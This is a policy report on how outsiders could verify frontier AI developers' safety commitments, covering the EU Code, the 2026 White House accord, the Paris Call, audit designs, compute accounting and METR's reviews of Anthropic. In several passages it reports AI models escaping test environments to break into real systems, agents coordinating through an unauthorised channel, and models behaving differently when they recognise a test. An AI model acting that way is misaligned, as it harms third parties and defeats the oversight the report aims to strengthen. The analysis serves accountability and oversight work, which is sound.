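These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

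The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed all three. xAI signed only the one on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, so its refusal mainly changes how it must prove compliance.

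The safety chapter contains the most testable promises any of these developers have made. A company must report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model may have been involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed or that it couldn't find anyone qualified.

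The main drawback is that much of this evidence goes to the AI Office in confidence. The public may see only a summary, so a study like Wang and colleagues' could give a low score to a company that complies fully.

### The September 2026 accord

The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is the heading of the signed text according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. President Trump posted the same text on Truth Social under the White House's name for it, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

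September's reports name xAI as one of the six signatories, while the White House's December statement names SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The table sets the accord's four layers of control beside the dates agreed on 3 December:

| Layer | Promise in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls** | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure they don't break into other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
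| **Internal team** | Make sure the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| **External auditor** | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| **Board committee** | Oversee the first three layers and receive their reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

None of these dates has arrived yet, so nobody can say whether the companies have met them. The roadmap is the only item that a company must announce, so it need not name its auditor or publish its standards. The committee's January meeting is only an aim, so missing it would not break a commitment. The committee may also have little to review, because the standards are due on the same day.

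The December wording also differs slightly from September's. The original promise was that models would not access technical systems in "unintended" ways, while the December statement quoted by CNA says "unexpected". The change may be accidental, but a developer that knows its models sometimes break out of tests could argue that the next escape was not unexpected and so did not break the promise.

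Before the signing, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A similar incident today would probably be a breach, because the companies have since promised to "ensure" that it doesn't happen. The government's task force told AI companies in October to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but none of December's five dated commitments mentions doing so.

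Five of the six signatories had also signed the 2023 commitments, and they averaged 71% in Wang and colleagues' study. The accord improves on the earlier text by requiring an outside auditor, an internal team and a board committee. But the 2023 text required companies to publish reports on their models, while under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the board. Anyone scoring companies' compliance with the accord from public documents would therefore have very little evidence.

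Duball reports that President Trump defended self-policing partly by saying it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. That is a reason to use skilled auditors, but it doesn't explain why they should report only to the company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and its text says governments might later make these steps law.

### The Paris Call

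On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that ended with a declaration signed by governments and companies. The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI.

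The Dutch list could be newer, since the Call is open to more signatures. However, its nine states are France and the eight others whose leaders, according to ABC Color, took part in the meeting, so someone may have copied the list of participants. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six states on the evening after the Dutch list appeared. Six states and nine companies are on both official lists, but it is uncertain whether the other three states and Sakana AI signed.

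The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in both the Paris Call and the September accord.

The most testable terms of the Call are these:

- The signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and create a public repository for them.
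- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- Developers will have a way to shut down any model they control, including during training and internal use.
- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

The Call sets no deadline for any of these. It commits developers to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that changes nothing could reasonably say that it has complied.

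Another clause, which sounds much stricter, commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. Its effect depends on where a company operates. In the EU, the AI Act already requires compliance. In the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the federal government mostly leaves developers to police themselves, so the clause requires less of them there.

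Governments don't seem to have agreed on how prominent verification should be. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text list it among the areas that urgently need results, alongside transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian text has the same sentence without the word "verification". The omission may be left over from an earlier draft.

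CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc says it sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce it. The French presidency says the Call brings together company commitments to a coordinated international response for the first time. That overstates its novelty, since companies from several continents made such commitments in Seoul, and the Call cites them. The Call's main advance is the promise to publish comparable results, if the signatories keep it.

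### Three promises an outsider could test

Most of these promises could be made testable without asking much more of the companies. The numbers below are only examples:

| Promise now | Testable version | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure that models do not access technical systems "in unintended ways" (September accord) | If a model enters a system without its owner's permission, the company tells the owner within 7 days of the break-in and publishes an account within 30 | The owner's records show a break-in by the model, and no notice arrived in time |
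| Have "fail-safe mechanisms" to shut models down (Paris Call) | Twice a year, on a day an outside observer picks, the company stops every internal copy of its most capable model within 30 minutes and publishes the time it took | The observer finds a copy still running after 30 minutes, or the company refuses the drill |
| Limit access to model weights to the staff who need it (White House, 2023) | Every three months, the company publishes how many people can copy the full weights of its most capable model, and keeps the number below 50 | An auditor finds 50 or more people on the access list, or a different number from the published one |

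The first rewrite turns a promise about models into a promise about the company. An absolute ban on break-ins would punish honest but unlucky companies as well as careless ones, whereas a company can control whether it reports a break-in. The reporting deadline starts at the break-in rather than when the company notices it, which gives the company a reason to keep watching its models. The original ban could also stay in place, so that a company couldn't excuse any number of break-ins by reporting them promptly.

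The drill covers only internal copies, so customers wouldn't lose their service. It would still interrupt research, and a company might reasonably ask for a time limit. Disclosing how many people have access to the weights would help a thief very little, which answers part of the security objection. But outsiders couldn't learn from that number whether those people are trustworthy or whether a hacker could get in without them.

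Precise promises can also encourage companies to do the minimum. Under a limit of 50, a company with 20 people on its access list might let it grow to 49, and staff might rehearse for a shutdown drill while neglecting other emergencies. But negotiators can revise a number that turns out to be too lax. A developer that thinks 50 is too strict can propose its own figure, which outsiders can compare with what its competitors accept.

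## What would a monitor need to see inside an AI company?

A monitor could check what an AI company does, what its models do, or how much computing power it uses and for what. Each needs different evidence. Meeting minutes and system logs can show whether a company ran the tests it promised, but somebody has to run the model to learn whether it will help a user make a nerve agent. Chip counts and electricity bills can show that a company had the means to train an undisclosed model.

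A monitor can easily test whether a safeguard works without checking whether it is applied to every chat. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million chats involving contractors (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An auditor who tested the filters during that time could have found that they worked. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to compare the number of chats the company handled with the number its filters had screened.

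### What the company does

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, set out how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They leave aside whether the framework is any good, which would take a separate "adequacy review". Their design comes down to six questions, with three possible answers to each:

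| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reviews?** | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| **What evidence do they use?** | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
| **How do they judge compliance?** | Grade the framework's promises as written | Use a short list of controls | Use a full list of controls |
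| **What do outsiders learn?** | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for key parties | A summary, with detailed results for key parties |
| **What does the company do about a breach?** | Carries on as before | Delays certain work until it complies in a few key areas | Delays certain work until it complies in more key areas |
| **When?** | When the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

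The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience conducting compliance reviews and handling secrets, but Homewood and colleagues rate their AI expertise as low. Evaluation firms such as METR have more AI expertise but less of that experience, so the more ambitious option is to pair the two kinds of firm.

The four kinds of evidence differ in how close they are to what happened. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how a company means to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as process documents and approval emails, shows how it turns those intentions into steps. Operational evidence comes from interviews, message threads and sitting in on meetings. Technical evidence comes from the company's systems and includes logs, test results and limited access to a model's weights. For example, board minutes might record a decision to test every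 model, but only the logs would show that the tests ran.

More revealing evidence also tends to be more sensitive. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest three precautions that are ordinary in banking and defence: reviewers read the most sensitive documents in a secure room, the company logs every file they open, and no single reviewer has access to everything.

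To judge compliance, a reviewer has to turn vague promises into something testable. One way is to break each promise into "controls", which are specific measures that the reviewer can mark as present or absent. Suppose a company promises that its safety case (a written argument that a model is safe enough to use) will stay accurate after the model's release. Homewood and colleagues break this promise into five controls: two named people who monitor the safety case, a procedure for escalating incidents, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls.

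All five could be in place even if the safety case is badly wrong. The company, or a firm it hires, also writes the controls before the review, so it can choose easy ones. If several companies have made the same promise, a monitor would need a common list of controls, or a pass at one company wouldn't mean the same as a pass at another.

The design is weakest in how it handles a bad result. Even under the comprehensive approach, the company decides in advance which areas are "key", and it may choose which of the reviewer's findings it agrees with. The annual schedule is also slow for an industry that releases several models a year. Homewood and colleagues discuss reviews before each major release. Staff tend to behave better around a review, so this timing would also make them most careful when the risk is highest. But a review could then delay a launch, which companies would probably resist.

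A review that combined the minimalist answers would have an accounting firm read organisation charts and grade vague promises as they stand, and the company would then announce that the review took place. The company could advertise this as a third-party compliance review, but outsiders would learn almost nothing from it. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either this version or the more ambitious one the first time. For a shared commitment, only the more ambitious version seems worth having, because it at least includes publishing a result.

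### How sure can an auditor be?

Two auditors can both report that a company keeps its promises when one has read its policies and the other has searched its servers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs, to tell such reports apart:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What a good result tells outsiders | Can anyone do it now? |
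|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Some non-public information, and a good deal of trust in what the company says | Mostly that a particular system has the properties the company claims | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| **AAL-2** | More non-public information and less trust in the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Soon, for the leading developers |
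| **AAL-3 and AAL-4** | Very few untested assumptions, across all the relevant systems and processes | At AAL-4, that the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

Access increases with the level and includes model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews. When material is too sensitive even for a vetted auditor, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting an AI system analyse it and pass on only a summary.

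AAL-2 would probably be enough to catch honest mistakes such as the missing filters, because a company that doesn't know about a lapse has no reason to hide the records that reveal it. It would be much less useful against a company that lies. Governments that suspect each other of cheating would want AAL-4, which nobody can yet deliver.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate, audit or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They would get more work if companies adopted the proposal, but they also know better than most what information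 they currently can't get.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees a narrower role for outsiders. Its report on third-party assessments describes three functions: confirming a developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing the reasoning, testing the model with the outsiders' own methods (which the Forum calls robustness), and supplementing the developer's staff when the developer lacks expertise or time. The report explicitly leaves out broader AI auditing and checks of regulatory compliance.

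Under this approach, an outsider could repeat Anthropic's tests of its bioweapons filters, attack the filters in new ways, or help design better ones. None of this would check whether the filters were on. The Forum acknowledges that document reviews also leave this unchecked, since documents describe how a system is meant to work. It also acknowledges that repeating a test properly requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact original prompts, which are often hard to get.

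The Forum's kind of assessment is still necessary because an auditor who only checks that a company ran its promised tests won't notice if the tests are worthless. For example, a company might measure how much a model knows about pathogens, when the danger depends on whether the model can help someone make one.

### What the model does

Passing a model evaluation shows that one version of one model did well on one set of tests. To judge whether a company kept its promises, a monitor mostly needs other facts, such as who ran the tests, when they ran them, and whether the company then released the version they tested.

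The company may also have run a test more than once. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, and the company tries five slightly different versions. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 67%. An evaluator who sees only that pass will draw the wrong conclusion, so even judging the model requires a record of every test the company ran.

Test results also transfer poorly to real use. Anthropic published several of the reasons in November 2026, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Scores can change when a question goes from multiple-choice to open-ended, or when the answer options are reordered. Many tests ask a single question, but people who want harmful information often approach it gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may provide it by the fifth. If a model has a 2% chance of providing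 harmful information at each message, it will do so in about 10% of five-message conversations and 33% of twenty-message ones.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but it fails people who need help. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its abilities, which is sensible, but the results apply to a version that no customer uses.

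Tests can miss rare failures that add up when a model is widely used. If a model never fails in 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Over ten million conversations, that would be 30,000 failures.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Conversely, a model may mistake a real system for part of a test. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation, but an evaluation partner had mistakenly connected the models to the internet.

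Model evaluations are still the only direct evidence of what a model can do. A bad result is often more informative than a good one because it proves that the model can fail, whereas a good result may only mean that nobody asked a question that would have revealed a failure.

### How much computing power, and for what?

Neither a compliance review nor a model evaluation will find a model that the company leaves off its list. Training a large model takes many chips for a long time, however, and these are harder to hide than a file. The amount of training is roughly

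operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 100,000 chips for 29 days, or 10,000 chips for more than nine months.

A monitor can therefore account for chip time much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. Suppose the company can show that it used 120 million to serve customers, 60 million for declared training and 20 million for experiments, and that the chips were idle for 12 million. That leaves 4 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The company could not have trained a secret model of 10²⁶ operations from scratch with those hours, but it could have pushed a model at 95% of the limit slightly over it. So the monitor should look most closely at runs that the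 company says stopped just below the limit.

These figures depend on the company telling the truth about what its chips were doing, and proposals for agreements between states mostly try to avoid relying on that. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips:

- One layer is security features inside the chips, which could record or limit what they do.
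- Two layers use separate devices attached to the chips, for example to watch network traffic or the power they draw.
- Three layers rely on people, through such means as whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff.

The layers are meant to back each other up. If each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, independently of the others, all six together would detect 98% of violations. But a government that controls its staff well enough to silence one of them can probably silence all of them. If that disables the three human layers, the detection rate falls to 88%.

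The human layers are also the ones a monitor could use soonest. Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technical layers. Chips that report on their own use, for instance, would have to withstand tampering by an owner who physically holds them and has a national laboratory to help take them apart.

Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with purchase records. They could look at how the chips are connected, since large training runs need fast links between chips. They could also put seals on the cabling and return without warning. None of this needs new technology, but inspectors who walk around a data centre learn more than a sensor would report, so a state has to trust them more. Inspectors can also visit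 only the data centres they know about, so they need satellite images, electricity data or tips to find the rest.

A monitor would find it harder to establish what the chips are doing than to count them. One proposal is for the developer to save regular snapshots of a model during training. The verifier then picks a stretch between two snapshots at random, repeats that part of the training, and checks that it produces the later snapshot. The verifier could do this in Scher and Thiergart's shared data centre without the developer having to give away the model.

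Companies could provide the simpler accounts today. During an assessment in autumn 2026, METR saw Anthropic's figures for how much training compute went to each area of its work, according to a METR text that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. But even perfect accounts only measure how much computing went into a model. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less, so a threshold set in computing operations will miss a growing number of dangerous models unless somebody keeps lowering it.

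### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own risks several times, with different access each time. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews. In March 2026, it read five passages that the public couldn't see and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). In a review published that May, it found a miscounted survey answer and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026).

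The October 2026 review drew on less material. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report that Anthropic published that August, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

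In the section under review, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims nobody intended. It based this on a chain of claims, including that the models probably can't do much harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from other kinds of misalignment.

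Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Those grounds matter more than the verdict, because good safeguards may keep a company safe as its models improve, while limited capabilities protect people only until the next model or the one after. Anyone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not have learned the grounds.

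Anthropic had also withheld some examples from the public version of its risk report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could report this conclusion, but readers can't check it against the examples.

The reviewers examined whether Anthropic's argument about risk held up, not whether the company had kept a promise. They also saw less than Anthropic's own Mythos 5 model did. The Next Web reports that the company gave a copy of the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it to review the same risk assessment. That model is not a third party, but an AI reviewer chosen by a monitor could search far more material than a few visitors can, and might never need to show them most of it. The monitor would have to be sure that the AI reviewer was trustworthy, which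 is the same question these reports address.

METR staff then carried out a deeper assessment at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Besides the compute figures, they saw internal models' test results and forecasts for future models, and they interviewed staff. In the resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

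This is much closer to a compliance finding, and the wording of the public report mattered. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions. The public version acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's research, but put the speed-up below a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and that a higher figure was plausible. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report, so a reviewer had to establish which version applied.

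METR could publish its conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi particularly regrets the loss of METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. The lightweight review in October had no redactions and the deep one in November had many, probably because an outsider who sees more also sees more that the company won't let it publish.

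### One promise, from start to finish

Suppose several developers promise to have outsiders test every model above a stated threshold before releasing it. A monitor has to check whether one of them kept that promise last year.

The monitor first has to define the commitment's terms. For example, the threshold could be 10²⁶ training operations, including any later training of the same model. "Outsiders" could mean third parties who have at least 20 working days with the model, and "release" could mean the first use by anyone outside the company. The outsiders would have to test the version that the company releases, and further training that adds more than 1% to the original total would require a new test. The monitor also keeps a dated copy of these rules, since thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change its own framework at any time.

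The monitor then asks for these records:

| Record | What it shows | What makes it sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Model register** | Every model the company trained, with dates and parent models | Unreleased products |
| **Compute ledger** | Chip-hours for each project, and the total | Research priorities and costs |
| **Deployment logs** | Which version served which customers, and from when | Customers' identities |
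| **Testers' contracts and reports** | Who tested which version, when and for how long | Dangerous details of what the model can do |
| **Release approvals** | Who allowed the release and what they knew | Internal disagreements |

A monitor can check whether a company released the same model that outsiders tested without seeing the model's weights or training methods. Each version can have a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if anybody alters the file. If the fingerprint in the testers' report matches the one in the company's deployment log, the two versions are the same.

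The hardest part is making sure that no model is missing from the register. A company can leave things out without meaning to. After the break-ins by its models, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and that staff discovered those transcripts only while collecting files for METR. Anthropic then had software search about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million it picked out, and found nothing else as serious.

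A monitor should start with everything and narrow it down, because whoever compiles a list of relevant items may misjudge what is relevant. It would start with the total chip-hours and the full deployment logs and try to match each entry to the register. It would also ask the testers directly which models they had worked on, and ask staff in private whether they knew of any others.

Suppose the register lists 18 models, and the logs show ten in use, of which nine are in the register. If the register misses one model in ten overall, there are about 20 models, so the monitor should look for one more besides the one just found. This estimate assumes that models missing from one record are no more likely than others to be missing from the second. A company that was deliberately hiding a model would keep it out of both, so the monitor also needs the chip-hour ledger. In this example, the ledger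 shows that the company trained the missing model under the heading "research experiments".

The monitor ends up with five models above the threshold:

| Model | What happened | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Outsiders tested it for 25 days, and the company released the same version | Kept the promise |
| **B** | Outsiders tested it, then the company trained it for another 3% before release | Breach |
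| **C** | The tests ended two days after release | Breach |
| **D** | The company gave it to six business customers without a test or an entry in the register | Breach, and the register was wrong |
| **E** | Only staff have used it, and nobody outside has tested it | No breach |

Model A might be the most dangerous of the five. But this promise is only about testing, so the company would have kept it even if the testers had found that model A could help build a biological weapon and the company had released it anyway. The breach with model C may have done no harm. The monitor should report that the company kept the promise with model A and broke it with model C, and discuss how serious each case is in a separate passage.

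If the company had refused to show the deployment logs, the monitor could only have reported the refusal and said that it could not tell whether the company had kept the promise.

Model E exposes a gap in the promise, because developers often use their most capable models internally long before they sell them, or without ever selling them. Anthropic's August report, for example, covers an unreleased model called Model 2. A model can do damage before release, as the OpenAI agents did when they attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. The signatories could add a rule that outsiders must test any model above the threshold within, say, 30 days of its first internal use. They would also need to secure the outsiders' test environment.

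METR (2026) considers it much more promising to assess a whole company at regular intervals than to assess each model when it goes on sale. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's pilot of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models, including their raw reasoning, but kept the right to redact its report and to withdraw. A monitor of a shared commitment could accept redactions if it could disclose them, but not a right to withdraw, because a company that expected a bad finding would use it.

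The monitor can publish most of its findings without giving away anything valuable. The names and release dates of models A, B and C are already public, and the monitor can add who tested each one, when, and whether the version matched. It need only say that a model was above the threshold, since the exact number of operations would help rivals estimate costs. It can leave out the six customers' names and anything in the testers' reports that would help someone build a weapon. Model E is harder, because competitors may learn something just from knowing it exists. The monitor could wait six months before mentioning it, and meanwhile publish a fingerprint of the whole register so that the company couldn't edit the entry unnoticed.

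The monitor should also disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether any finding depended on the redacted material, as METR was able to do in November. The published result might then read: "The company released four models above the threshold. Outsiders tested one of them as promised. We found the fourth model in the deployment logs, and there may be another we did not find."

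## Which bodies could monitor AI developers across borders?

No existing international body could carry out the review in that example. The bodies with skilled testers get their access from one or two governments or from the companies themselves, while those that most countries belong to have few testers and no right to inspect a company.

| | What it does now | Who belongs | Testers and access | United States and China |
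|---|---|---|---|---|
| **International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science** | Agrees methods for testing models | Nine countries and the EU | Skilled testers in some national institutes, but no right of access | The US belongs, China doesn't |
| **EU AI Office** | Enforces EU law on general-purpose models | The 27 EU states | Its own technical staff, and a legal right to documents and models | Neither has a say, but their companies must obey to sell in the EU |
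| **OECD** | Publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire | 38 mostly rich countries | Policy analysts, who see what companies send them | The US belongs, China doesn't |
| **UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue** | Summarise research and give governments a forum | All 193 UN members | 40 researchers, with no right of access | Both belong, but the US opposes anything like global governance |
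| **Industry standards body** | Proposal only | Developers | The companies' own experts, with access by contract | Probably the easiest for Washington to accept |
| **New agency** | Proposal only | Whoever joins | It would have to hire staff and negotiate access | The US rejects the idea, and China prefers a UN framework |

### Bodies that can test models

Governments founded the International Network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That institute represents Britain, which coordinates the Network.

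In July 2026 the Network finished its first guidance on best practice. It covers automated tests, in which software puts questions to a language model and often uses another model to score the answers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the guidance is partly for third-party evaluators. Members have also run joint exercises on testing models in many languages and on testing AI agents. Japan's AI Safety Institute says the exercises involved ten countries.

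This is useful groundwork, because institutes that test differently can't easily tell whether their results conflict. But it covers only model evaluation, so it wouldn't help anyone carry out a compliance review.

Each institute also answers to its own government. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in February 2026 that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network (NIST, 2026).

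An institute can suddenly lose access to the models it reviews. The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government AI body in the world, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until US authorities had reviewed them. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration dropped the request in October after a British minister lobbied against it, according to the Telegraph. If the institute had been responsible for a finding on that model, it could only have reported that it hadn't seen the model.

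The EU AI Office has a much stronger right of access. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from a developer and test the model itself, with the source code if necessary, and it can fine a company that refuses. But it is part of the European Commission, which regulates one market and may want European developers such as Mistral to do well. The Act's duties also mostly concern models on the EU market, so the Office has less power over a model that a company uses only internally in California.

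The OECD can't compel anyone, and companies choose what to disclose in its questionnaire. Its strength is peer review. Under its bribery convention, for example, officials from member countries examine how well other members enforce their laws. It could review how governments supervise AI developers in the same way, but that would check governments rather than companies, and China isn't a member.

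Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. Such a body could work quickly and pay for scarce experts. It could also have power over its members. American stockbrokers, for example, must belong to FINRA, a private body that writes rules for them, inspects them and can expel them. But FINRA's power comes from the law that makes brokers join and from the government regulator that supervises it. Without a similar law and regulator, an AI standards body could be as ineffective as the chemical industry's Responsible Care code. A body run by American companies would also struggle to bind Chinese ones.

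### Bodies with many members

According to Finlay (2026) in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, all 193 UN member states agreed to create the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 researchers from different regions and disciplines. The panel published its first assessment in July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres says that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

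The panel is willing to discuss companies by name. In September it described how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts. But it can't demand a company's records, so it relies on what companies and outside investigators disclose.

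A wide membership can add evidence as well as legitimacy. In a November brief, the panel stressed the value of countries testing models in their own languages. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Testers in London and Washington could approve a model without noticing that it gives dangerous advice in Haitian Creole.

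Many countries can't yet do this testing. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, says high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A body that gives every state a vote could still depend on a few rich members for nearly all its evidence.

In July 2026 China founded a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai, with 29 signatory states, none of them in the G7 or the EU, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. China says other countries are welcome to join. But China is home to some of the developers that most need checking, so American companies would have as much reason to distrust WAICO as Chinese companies would to distrust an institute in Washington.

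Private groups can also work across borders. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, is building a public record of what organisations do to make AI responsible, and plans an annual report based on it. The record should open in spring 2027. It relies on organisations describing their own work, so at first it will be closer to the OECD's questionnaire than to an audit.

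### What governments have asked for

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from twenty states, along with the president of the European Commission, endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland led the initiative. The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

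"Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into companies, or only publishing methods for others to use. The signatories also don't say who would discover that a model had crossed a threshold, which would have to happen before the institution could convene anyone. The list includes Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, so this isn't only a Western initiative. But neither the United States nor China endorsed it, and Britain and France weren't on the published list.

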